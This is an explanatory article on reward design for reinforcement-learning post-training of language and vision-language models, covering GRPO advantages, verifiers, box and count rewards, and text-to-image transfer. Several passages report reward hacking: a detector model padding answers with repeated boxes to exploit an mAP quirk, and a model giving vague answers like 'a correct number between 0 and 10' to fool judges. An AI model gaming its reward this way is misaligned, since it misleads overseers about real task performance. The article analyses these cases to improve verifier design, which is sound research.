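# Reward design in the post-training of text-only and multimodal language models: what carries over from text to images

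## How reinforcement learning uses rewards, and what an image adds

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then put it through post-training, a shorter series of stages that teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt and a program or another model scores the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and reward design means deciding what earns a high score.

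Researchers developed most current methods of reward design on text, in school and competition mathematics, programming and conversation. Many models now also accept images, and their developers would like to reuse these methods for prompts that contain a photograph, a chart or a geometry figure. Adding an image hardly changes the algorithm, but it considerably changes what the score means.

### The parts of a vision-language model

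A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. The common design has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the third part, an ordinary language model, uses for words. Qwen 2.5 VL is a widely used family of VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in these models the patch vectors enter the language model's context alongside the vectors for tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes as text.

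The projector also compresses the image. In Qwen3-VL, as in its predecessor, Qwen 2.5 VL, it merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen Team first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen (their parameters held fixed), and then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion more.

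Developers commonly freeze the vision encoder during reinforcement learning. *Vision-G1* (2025) does so, citing earlier practice. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) found some evidence for this in tests on two 38-billion-parameter models, where freezing the encoder improved average performance, possibly because training on long chains of reasoning disturbs the fit between the visual features and the language model. The practice isn't universal, though, and one result favors training the encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, on a 3-billion-parameter VLM. When the encoders were tested alone, the one trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the one trained with SFT by 1.93 percentage points on image classification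 and 1.83 on segmentation.

If the image encoder is frozen, a reward can change only how the language model uses the features it receives. A reward cannot recover a detail that the encoder drops, such as a thin gridline.

### From a score to an update

Much recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each of the model's answers against a known correct one and the result is the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, introduced the name. For its school mathematics problems, the program compares the last number in the model's answer with the correct one.

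Two terms from reinforcement learning are needed to write the method down. The policy, π, is the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. A rollout is one complete answer, including its reasoning, sampled from the policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, give the objective for a VLM, which is to find the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[R(o, a)]

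where R(o, a) = 1 if the answer in rollout o is equivalent to the reference answer a, and 0 otherwise.

The E means that J is an average score, taken over examples drawn from the dataset (an image I, a question q and a reference answer a) and rollouts o sampled from π(o | I, q). Removing I gives the objective for text. The version in *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. When the Tülu team weakened that penalty, the model drifted further and its average score on a wider set of benchmarks usually fell.

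The objective defines a better policy and leaves open how to find one. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw reward is hard to use by itself, since full marks on an easy question are no news. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) therefore trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. The advantage of rollout i is

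A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less so.

Suppose a trainer samples five rollouts for one question. A rollout earns half a point for a correct answer and half a point for following the required format, which puts the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also weights the two equally. Two rollouts have the correct answer and the required format, two have the format but the wrong answer, and one has neither.

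| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.60 |

The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.70, so the standard deviation is √(0.70/5) ≈ 0.37. Rollouts 3 and 4 earned half marks but have a negative advantage because their reward is below the group mean. If all five answers were wrong and four had the correct format, the mean would be 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2. The same half mark would then earn an advantage of +0.5, and the model would learn only the format from that group.

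The table calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the group size, the convention given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by one less than the group size, which here gives a standard deviation of 0.42 and a top advantage of 0.96. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of the group's rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. DeepSeek sampled sixteen rollouts per question. With that number and a reward of 1 or 0, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.87. If eight answers are correct, each gets an advantage of 1.

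To update the model, GRPO divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and clips the ratio to a band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the model. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in the rollout carries the same advantage, so if the rollout ends badly, the update lowers the probability of a sound first line along with everything else.

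If all five rollouts earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, each r_i equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) Apart from any penalty for drifting, the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. When Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter VLM in *VL-Rethinker*, questions with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% of the total at the start to under 20% after 256 gradient steps. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, remove questions whose advantages are all zero during training. Without this filter, accuracy rose for a while and then fell almost to zero.

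### Where the rewards come from

GRPO can use numerical rewards from very different sources. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, covers a wide range of them. Four of these sources matter most for VLMs.

A verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an extracted answer matches the reference. The rules for matching answers about images need extra care. A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people, or another model, would prefer, so it can score a reply that has no single correct form. A judge is a language model or VLM prompted to grade an answer, often with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria graded one at a time. A process reward model scores the steps of the reasoning, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it.

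A verifier is the narrowest of these reward sources and the hardest to fool. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic because, in its experience, learned reward models led to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended task better) in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had no such rules for general questions, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. The Tülu team tried adding reward-model scores to the verifier's on school mathematics and got better results from the verifier alone.

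### From text mathematics to images, early 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. Its first model was trained with rewards for correctness and format only, and with no worked examples written by people. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method was unusually simple for such a large gain, and researchers began trying it on vision-language models within weeks.

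In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) list several early attempts. R1-V applied GRPO to counting objects, and its 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one on that task. LMM-R1 trained first on text problems, then on a limited set of image problems. Visual-RFT targeted perception tasks instead of mathematics. Kimi k1.5, a model from a commercial laboratory, had already achieved competitive results on image reasoning, but Meng and colleagues complain that its developers released neither the model nor the training data.

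Meng and colleagues changed DeepSeek's reward very little, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for following the format. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,616 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems with figures. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on their own test of school mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from about 53.5 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 57.7.

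Shen and colleagues used the same algorithm with a different check. The model had to draw a box around an object described in a sentence, and the reward was the area where the predicted and reference boxes overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. A verifier can therefore give partial credit. Trained this way, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.16 on a test set unlike its training data, compared with 54.82 after supervised fine-tuning.

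In text mathematics, reinforcement learning often lengthens the reasoning and brings out self-checking, but these effects carried over less reliably to images. Wang, Qu and colleagues rarely saw them in vision-language training and eventually appended prompts telling the model to reconsider. Meng and colleagues did report moments of self-checking in their model, so the difference may depend on the data or the starting model. None of these papers isolates the cause.

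### Misreading and misreasoning

The image I and the question q are both inputs in the objective, but the language model can work directly only on the question, which arrives as words. The contents of the image must first be extracted, and the extraction can fail. An answer can therefore be wrong in two ways. In a perception error, the model misreads the image, for example by miscounting objects, following the wrong arrow, or reading 70 on an axis as 60. In a reasoning error, the model reads the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

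In an invented example, a bar chart shows a shop's monthly sales as 40 in January and 70 in March. The model is asked how much monthly sales rose between the two months. The reference answer is 30, and the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | January, as read | March, as read | Calculation | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 70 − 40 | 30 | 1 | +1 |
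| B | 40 | 60 | 60 − 40 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 70 + 40 | 110 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 45 | 75 | 75 − 45 | 30 | 1 | +1 |

Rollout B misreads the chart but does the arithmetic correctly. Rollout C reads the chart correctly but adds where it should subtract. They need different corrections, but both receive −1 on every token, so the update discourages B's correct subtraction along with its misreading. Rollout D misreads both bars by the same amount, so the errors cancel and it receives full reward. (Separately, a model can earn reward on some questions without using the image at all.) If the question had given the two figures in words, there would be no bars to misread, and a wrong answer would be much stronger evidence of a reasoning error.

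Over thousands of questions, some of this noise averages out. Accurate reading and correct subtraction are both more common in rewarded rollouts than in failed ones, which is presumably why rewarding the final answer improves VLMs. But averaging doesn't correct a consistent misreading. If every rollout misreads the March value as 60, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal, even though this is where the model most needs correction.

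A result from Meng and colleagues is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. They sampled eight answers per mathematics problem before and after training. Accuracy clearly improved on problems the original model had solved at least once, while the number of problems with no correct answers barely changed. They attribute these remaining failures to missing knowledge, but persistent misreading would produce the same counts of correct answers.

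Wang, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 20 wrong answers from each benchmark in a broad set and had annotators label the main cause of each. The answers came from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large recent model that had already been through RLVR. Perception errors were the most common, followed by reasoning errors. Gaps in knowledge and invented details were less common. Asked to add up the dots on five ladybirds, the model miscounted three of the insects by one dot each, then added its five numbers correctly and got 22 instead of 19. In another case, it accurately described a car's positions in three pictures but concluded that the car was leaving a parking space when it was entering one. A verifier gives both answers zero, even though the model misread the image only in the first case.

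These labels call for some caution because annotators had to pick one primary cause per answer. A misreading early in a long chain often produces bad reasoning later, so the line between perception and reasoning errors depends partly on where annotators stopped looking. The samples also come only from failures, on benchmarks with their own mix of tasks. Still, this evidence makes it hard to argue that perception is solved, even in a strong model.

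Changing the questions can make a final-answer reward more informative. Wang, Liu and colleagues built questions as chains, in which the model must find one object before it can identify the next, and the final answer is a number. The model is less likely to reach the right number by guessing or through errors that cancel out, so a correct answer usually implies correct steps. A wrong answer still doesn't show which step failed. Training with full chains gave an average of 70.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for chains cut in half and 64.3 for single-step questions.

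### Method, skill and grader

People who claim that something "carries over" from text to images may mean any of three things.

Method transfer concerns whether a reward-based training procedure used for text also works on image tasks. In their box-drawing experiment, for example, Shen and colleagues took GRPO and rule-based rewards from text, wrote a new rule, trained on images and got a better model.

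Skill transfer occurs when a skill the model learned on one kind of input, text or images, also appears on the other. The Qwen Team trained smaller versions of Qwen3-VL to imitate a stronger teacher on text alone, and reports significant gains in reasoning on both text and image tasks. That stage used no reward, so it illustrates skill transfer on its own.

A grader is whatever assigns the score, and grader transfer concerns whether one trained on text can judge answers about images. A text-only reward model given rollout B receives only a consistent argument that sales went from 40 to 60 and therefore rose by 20. Without the chart, it cannot detect an error. To screen candidate training answers, the Qwen Team used reward models derived from its own VLMs, with particular emphasis on whether an answer interpreted the image accurately. Only an experiment can settle whether a text-trained grader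 could judge such answers from a written description of the image, or after some extra training.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Meng and colleagues report gains from training on figures, so their results do not show what training on text would have done. Their reward came from an exact-match check, so no grader had to look at an image. The Qwen distillation result does not show whether GRPO works with images. A text-trained judge might agree closely with people on a fixed set of image answers and still make a poor reward once a policy has trained against it for a few thousand steps and learned to exploit what it misses.

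## Checking answers to questions about images

A verifier scores the model's text by a fixed procedure that doesn't use the image. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) breaks this procedure into three operations: the program extracts part of the output, normalizes it and compares it with a reference answer. The result of the comparison becomes the score.

In the example of the shop's bar chart, the reference answer is 30. Suppose a model, after some reasoning, puts "$30.00." in the box that its instructions require. The extractor copies the contents of the box, and normalization removes the dollar sign, the final period and the zeros after the decimal point. The result matches the reference answer, so the reward is 1. But an answer can fail before the comparison starts. The verifier in *ARS-VLM* (2026), which scores mathematics problems with figures, reads the last complete box in the output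 and gives 0 to any response without one. A correct answer therefore gets 0 if its only box is missing the closing bracket.

### What carries over from text

A verifier built for text-only questions can also check numbers, formulas and option letters in answers to questions about images, because an answer such as "30" is the same string whether the question came with a chart or a paragraph.

The checks carry over with their faults, though. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran the results through four common text verifiers. The verifiers' acceptance rates for these correct variants ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Difficult algebra caused few of the failures. In the default setting of math-verify, a popular library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures, and a trailing period could be enough to cause one. Another verifier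 had a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Xin trained no models, and real models produce odd variants less often than the test did, so these figures don't measure how much reward a training run loses.

One remedy is to clean the reference answers in advance. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe for VLMs, used a language model to strip units and currency symbols, convert numbers to decimals and reduce each multiple-choice answer to a single letter. It then dropped most questions whose answers would need a judgment about meaning. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on knowledge and recognition questions (such as naming a bird) from 62.5 to 64.6, but barely changed its scores on chart and science questions.

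### Text, charts and counts

Tasks that consist of reading the image need different comparisons. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open VLMs from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives a neat example: "43" and "43.0" are equivalent in mathematics but not in text recognition, where the job is to copy what is on the page. Its reward for text recognition uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

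reward = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

The table applies this and some other checks to invented answers. The 5% tolerance is an assumption.

| Task | Reference | Answer | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43 | 43.0 | Numerical equality | 1 |
| Text recognition | 43 | 43.0 | Edit distance | 0.5 |
| Value read from a chart | 70 | 69 | Within 5% | 1 |
| Year read from a chart | 2015 | 2016 | Exact match | 0 |
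| Counting | 20 | 19 | Exact match | 0 |
| Counting | 20 | 19 | Partial credit | 0.475 |

Edit distance suits long passages, where an all-or-nothing check would nearly always return zero. But it weights all characters equally. On a page of 1,000 characters, one misread digit lowers the reward by only a thousandth, even if the digit is part of an invoice total.

Chart values get a tolerance because a reader has to estimate the height of a bar that ends between two gridlines. The GLM verifier exempts years, presumably because 2015 and 2016 differ by only 0.05%, so almost any relative tolerance would accept one for the other.

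For counting, developers disagree. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses exact matching. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (2026) gives an exact count 1 and a wrong one

½ × max(0, 1 − |count − reference| / D)

where D scales the error to the size of the count. With D = 20, an answer of 19 earns 0.475 and an answer of 12 earns 0.3. If all of a group's rollouts miscount, exact matching teaches nothing, while partial credit still favors 19 over 12. Near misses can't earn more than half, so an exact count always keeps a clear lead. Without that cap, a model could do well by estimating. *RemoteAgent* (2026), on satellite and aerial images, also scores counts by relative error but rejects large errors outright.

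A text-only experiment gives some support to partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a 0.8-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search tool under three different rewards, with the rest of the training setup fixed. The exact-match reward did worst with every random seed, even when the test also used exact match. The proposed explanation is that partial credit spreads out the rewards within a group, but the experiment does not establish this. It also covers only one small model and one training corpus.

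### Points and boxes

Some questions ask where an object is, and the model answers with coordinates. Shen and colleagues' reward for drawing boxes uses intersection over union (IoU) to measure overlap.

Suppose the reference box is 10 units by 10 and the model draws a box of the same size, shifted 2 units to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. A threshold reward, which is 1 for any IoU above 0.5, would be 1 for this box, while a graded reward would be 0.67. The difference matters more once GRPO compares several attempts, such as four rollouts with shifts of 1 to 4 units.

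| Shift | IoU = graded reward | Advantage, graded | Threshold reward | Advantage, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | +1.41 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.37 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.51 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0.43 | −1.27 | 0 | −1.73 |

The threshold reward teaches the model to find the right object and draw a box roughly around it. It reinforces the loose third box as much as the first, and once every rollout in the group scores above 0.5, the group provides no training signal. The graded reward still favors tighter boxes and makes the third one less likely.

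A higher IoU with the annotated box isn't always better, because annotators draw boxes by hand and make errors of a few pixels. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so IoUs of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce the same advantages as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Late in training, much of the signal from a graded reward may therefore come from annotators' errors.

Under both rewards, a box that just misses the object scores the same as one in the opposite corner of the image, because both have an IoU of zero. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) replaces IoU with a measure based on the distance between the predicted and correct boxes and their difference in size, which still scores the near miss better. This should matter most early in training, when many boxes miss the object entirely.

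Points have no area, so the verifier has to measure distance or check whether the point falls on the target. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses IoU or straight-line distance, depending on the task, and the reward strictly decreases as the error grows. In *PointRL* (2026), the program pairs the predicted points with the targets, then scores their accuracy, whether they cover all the targets, and whether the number of points is right. It also penalizes duplicate points and copying the position of a reference mark mentioned in the instruction.

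When an image contains several objects, the predicted boxes must be paired with the reference boxes, since the order in which the model lists them shouldn't matter. The usual method finds the one-to-one assignment with the greatest total IoU. The reward then depends heavily on what this total is divided by. Suppose a photograph shows two cars and the model draws four boxes, two perfect and two on empty road. *RemoteAgent* divides by the number of reference boxes, so the answer scores 2/2 = 1 and the spurious boxes don't lower the reward. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* divides by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever is larger, so the same answer scores 2/4 = 0.5.

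### How a detection reward went wrong

Shen and colleagues showed how a model behaves when extra boxes are not penalized. Besides their single-box task, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on object detection, where the prompt lists several kinds of object and the model must box and label every instance. Their first reward was mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, which rises when the model finds objects and normally falls when it draws false boxes.

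The standard software for computing mAP leaves out any category that has no reference box in the image. This makes little difference to a benchmark average over thousands of images, but in training the verifier scored one image at a time, and the prompts deliberately included objects that weren't there. Adding a box for a requested object could therefore raise the reward if the object was present and had no effect if it was absent. The model learned to report every requested object as present, and its answers grew longer and longer, full of repeated boxes, while still receiving high rewards.

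The fix was to multiply the score by a penalty for surplus boxes:

reward = min(1, reference boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

With the penalty, a model that draws four boxes for two cars loses half its reward. On a filtered version of COCO, a standard set of photographs with labeled objects, the model scored 14.2 before reinforcement learning. Training with plain mAP as the reward lowered the score to 11.8, while training with the penalty raised it to 21.1. The model trained with the penalty also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

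Shen and colleagues caution that the penalty may make a model conservative and reduce its recall, the share of real objects it finds. In their results, recall rose at all three model sizes they tried. At the largest size, 32 billion parameters, it rose by only about one point, while precision rose by almost 17.

### One weak verifier among many

Training a general-purpose VLM requires many of these checks in one run. The reward system in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* is among the best documented, and the team released its code.

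Checking an answer begins with extracting it from the response. The team tried having a language model find the final answer, which worked for simple questions with a single number. Across many image tasks, however, the model made too many mistakes, especially when a response rambled or looped. The team therefore required the policy to mark its answer explicitly. The LaTeX box command used in text mathematics was hard to parse when the answer was itself a complex expression, such as a command for operating a computer screen, so the team added a dedicated pair of markers to the policy's vocabulary instead.

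Each domain then has its own module. The mathematics module compares numbers within a tolerance, and a language-model judge checks answers with physical units. If a written answer about a chart doesn't match the reference exactly, a judge decides whether it means the same thing. For grounding, the reward is the share of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold. The team recommends testing each module, like other software, on the kinds of answers its domain produces.

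A failed training run prompted this care. The verifier for science and mathematics was finely tuned, but the verifiers for two miscellaneous categories, questions about one image and questions about several, were not. On single-image questions, the model adjusted its outputs to raise the reward without any gain in accuracy. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After about step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall benchmark score declined. Scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, three tests of academic questions with images, dropped sharply even though the verifier for those subjects was sound.

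Habits rewarded on one task probably spread to others because all the tasks update the same parameters. The report attributes the collapse to the multi-image reward, but the run had two weak verifiers, and the curves alone can't show how much each contributed.

The team also gives examples of answers that fooled a verifier in pilot runs of more than 500 iterations. Asked to count, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered that the velocity was very close to that of light. Neither statement is false, and some language-model judges accepted them, but a check for an exact numerical match would have rejected both.

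A verifier that errs at random mostly adds noise, but if it accepts a recognizable kind of bad answer, the policy can learn to produce such answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors generally matters more than their rate.

### Qwen3-VL and the models of 2026

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, from November 2025, describes a similar framework, with shared machinery and separate reward logic for each task, but gives far less detail about the individual checks. The Qwen Team splits reinforcement learning into two stages. The first uses about 30,000 questions from text and image tasks, and rules or executed code can check the answer to every question. Task-specific prompts specify the answer format, and the team found no need for a separate format reward, but it penalizes answers in a different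 language from the question.

The second stage covers broader tasks and combines rules with a judge, which compares each response with a reference answer. The team added the judge because rules reject valid answers in unusual wording, and kept the rules because a model can exploit a learned grader. This stage also includes checkable questions that target specific bad habits, such as questions that require counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers or reading difficult clock faces. A model that answers from memory gets these wrong, so a simple exact-match check rewards models for looking at the image.

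When the team rewarded correct answers and coherent reasoning, the model tended to make a single tool call however hard the task was. So the team added a reward that compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

The open reports of 2026 still divide the work this way. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* uses IoU with matching for boxes, symbolic equivalence for mathematics, normalized matching for text recognition, and a judge for answers that are hard to put in a standard form. Its box reward combines the two options from the worked example. An answer can earn a high reward only if its worst box reaches a minimum IoU, and the average IoU then makes the reward graded. Sarch and colleagues likewise route each question to a reward suited to its task, and conclude from their ablations that training on many visual tasks at once requires this. Yu, Wang and colleagues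 (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, route at a finer level by applying verifiers to single criteria within an answer.

*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open, text-only language model from OpenAI, to verify answers to general visual questions. The Qwen Team also used a text model as the verifier when training tool use. Text-only graders can carry over to image questions when they have a trusted reference answer, because deciding whether "a gull" matches "seagull" requires only language. However, they cannot detect when the reference answer misdescribes the image.

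### Wrong answers and misformatted ones

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, argue that the usual binary reward hides a confusion. They write the verifier as a product,

V = V_f × V_c

where V_f is 1 if the response follows the required format and V_c is 1 if the answer is correct. Of the four possible combinations, three give zero. A correct answer outside the box, a wrong answer inside it and a wrong answer outside it all receive the same advantage. Format is a few discrete symbols, while images are high-dimensional, and Tang and colleagues think that training takes the easier route and masters the template before the picture.

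They also work out how much of the variation in reward reflects correctness. If a share p_f of rollouts has the right format and a share p_c has the right answer, independently of each other, the fraction is

(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f × p_c)

When half the answers are correct and half are well formatted, this is 0.5/0.75, or about two-thirds. It reaches 1 when every rollout follows the format. So the problem should be worst early in training, or in a model that has never learned the template. The GLM team taught its model the answer markers during supervised fine-tuning, before applying any reward. By this reasoning, that would remove most of the confusion.

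Tang and colleagues' remedy is a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 when the verifier cannot extract an answer, plus a small term that scores meaning regardless of format. This reward separates misformatted answers from wrong ones, but it still ranks a correct answer in the wrong format below a wrong answer in the right format. They combine it with training on five prompt templates and on adversarially perturbed instructions.

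To test the result, they reworded the instructions but not the questions. The MathVista score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO fell from 70.1% to 65.7%, below the untrained model's 69.6% on the same reworded prompts. Its score on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, fell from 48.1% to 41.4%. With the full method, the model scored 68.6% before the rewording and 68.9% after it on MathVista, and 49.3% before and 48.5% after on PathVQA.

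The fragility seems real, but there is little evidence that the reward causes it. Ordinary GRPO with five templates lost only 0.7 points on MathVista. Its average change under rewording across the three exam benchmarks was −0.6 points, compared with +0.6 for the full method, and Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive. They acknowledge that their ablation doesn't isolate the new reward's contribution, so varying the prompts may account for most of the improvement in robustness.

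### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Option letters are the easiest answers to check, but also the easiest to guess. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight independent guesses is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The rewards in the group then differ, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess. This adds noise to training on the questions the model is least able to answer. With a hard question that required an open answer, all eight rollouts would have received zero reward and there would have been no update.

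The GLM team converted multiple-choice questions with unique answers into fill-in-the-blank questions for this reason. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of binary questions, where a guess is right half the time, but kept other multiple-choice questions.

Converting multiple-choice questions to open ones also creates problems. A question such as "Which of these graphs shows the function?" makes no sense without its options. Even when the question still makes sense, the verifier has to check a number or phrase instead of one letter, which brings back the problems with periods and equivalent forms. The task may also become much harder. When Tang and colleagues rebuilt MathVista's multiple-choice questions as open ones, the score of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 68.4% to 21.4%, and the GRPO-trained model's score fell just as far.

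Guessing can't account for the whole gap. If a model could work out 21.4% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would score about 41% on the multiple-choice version, not 68.4%. Some of the remaining gap may come from correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected. Some probably comes from legitimate use of the options, since a model can rule out three lengths that don't fit a triangle without being able to calculate the fourth.

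## The same task in text form and in image form

The most direct way to test whether a reward method carries over from text to images is to pose the same task in both forms. For instance, a bar chart or a sentence could give the shop's sales, and the same verifier could check the answer. If the same training helps about as much in both forms, the method carries over, at least for that task. In practice, the two versions usually differ in more than the picture, so the comparison depends on what each experiment held fixed.

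### Card arithmetic and street navigation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on two tasks, each in text and image form. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must use the values of four playing cards to write an equation that equals 24. The text version lists the cards, and the image version shows a picture of them. In the other task, set in the V-IRL environment, the model navigates real city streets. It follows written directions that mention landmarks, such as a restaurant on a corner, and chooses a move at each point. The text version names any landmark in view, while the image version requires the model to spot it in a grid of street photographs.

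The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open VLM from Meta. After SFT to teach the output format, the team continued from the same checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal compute. Training updated every part of the model, including the vision encoder. During reinforcement learning, the model could retry after a failure, up to a total of five attempts per hand of cards.

A correct equation earned 5 points. A legal equation that did not equal 24 lost 1 point, an equation that used numbers not on the cards lost 2, and any other illegal equation lost 3. In navigation, a correct move earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

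A model can raise its score on a fixed game by memorizing patterns, so Chu and colleagues changed the rules for the test. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For navigation, training used compass directions and the test used relative ones, such as "slightly left". The table gives the percentages of card problems solved and of individual navigation moves that were correct, both under the changed rules.

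| Task | Form | Before | After RL | Change with RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Text | 11.5 | 15.0 | +3.5 | 3.4 |
| Cards | Image | 11.2 | 14.2 | +3.0 | 5.6 |
| Navigation | Text | 80.8 | 91.8 | +11.0 | 1.3 |
| Navigation | Image | 35.7 | 45.0 | +9.3 | 2.5 |

In percentage points, reinforcement learning helped almost as much with images as with text, and further SFT hurt performance in both. This is good evidence that the method carries over from text to images, although the gains in the card task are small. In the navigation task, however, reinforcement learning removed 57% of the remaining errors in the text version (11.0 of 19.2 points) but only 14% in the image version (9.3 of 64.3). On complete routes, where one wrong move means failure, success in the image version under the changed rules never exceeded 1%.

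The rewards also differed slightly. In the image version of the card game, the model lost another 1.5 points when it misidentified the cards. For the navigation task, the paper also lists a penalty of 1.5 for failing to detect a landmark. Chu and colleagues describe their reward as outcome-based, but these penalties apply directly to errors in perception. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model would have improved on the image version with the text version's reward alone.

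### Better reading as a by-product

Chu and colleagues also changed how each task looked without changing its rules. A model trained on black suits was tested on red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York was tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. Reinforcement learning raised the card score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. On the 18 routes, reinforcement learning raised success from 16.7% to 77.8% (from three routes to fourteen). The best earlier result was 44.0%.

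In the card game, the model has to write down the cards before its equation, so recognition could be scored separately. Recognition accuracy and success rate both rose with more reinforcement learning and fell with more SFT. The team tried ten further SFT runs with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, but none exceeded a 30% success rate, even under the training rules. They guess that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens in each example at the expense of the few that name the cards.

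The penalty for misread cards could account for some of the large improvement in recognition. A reward for the final answer alone might also have improved recognition, since a model that misreads a card rarely finds a valid equation. The experiment does not show how much the penalty and the answer reward each contributed.

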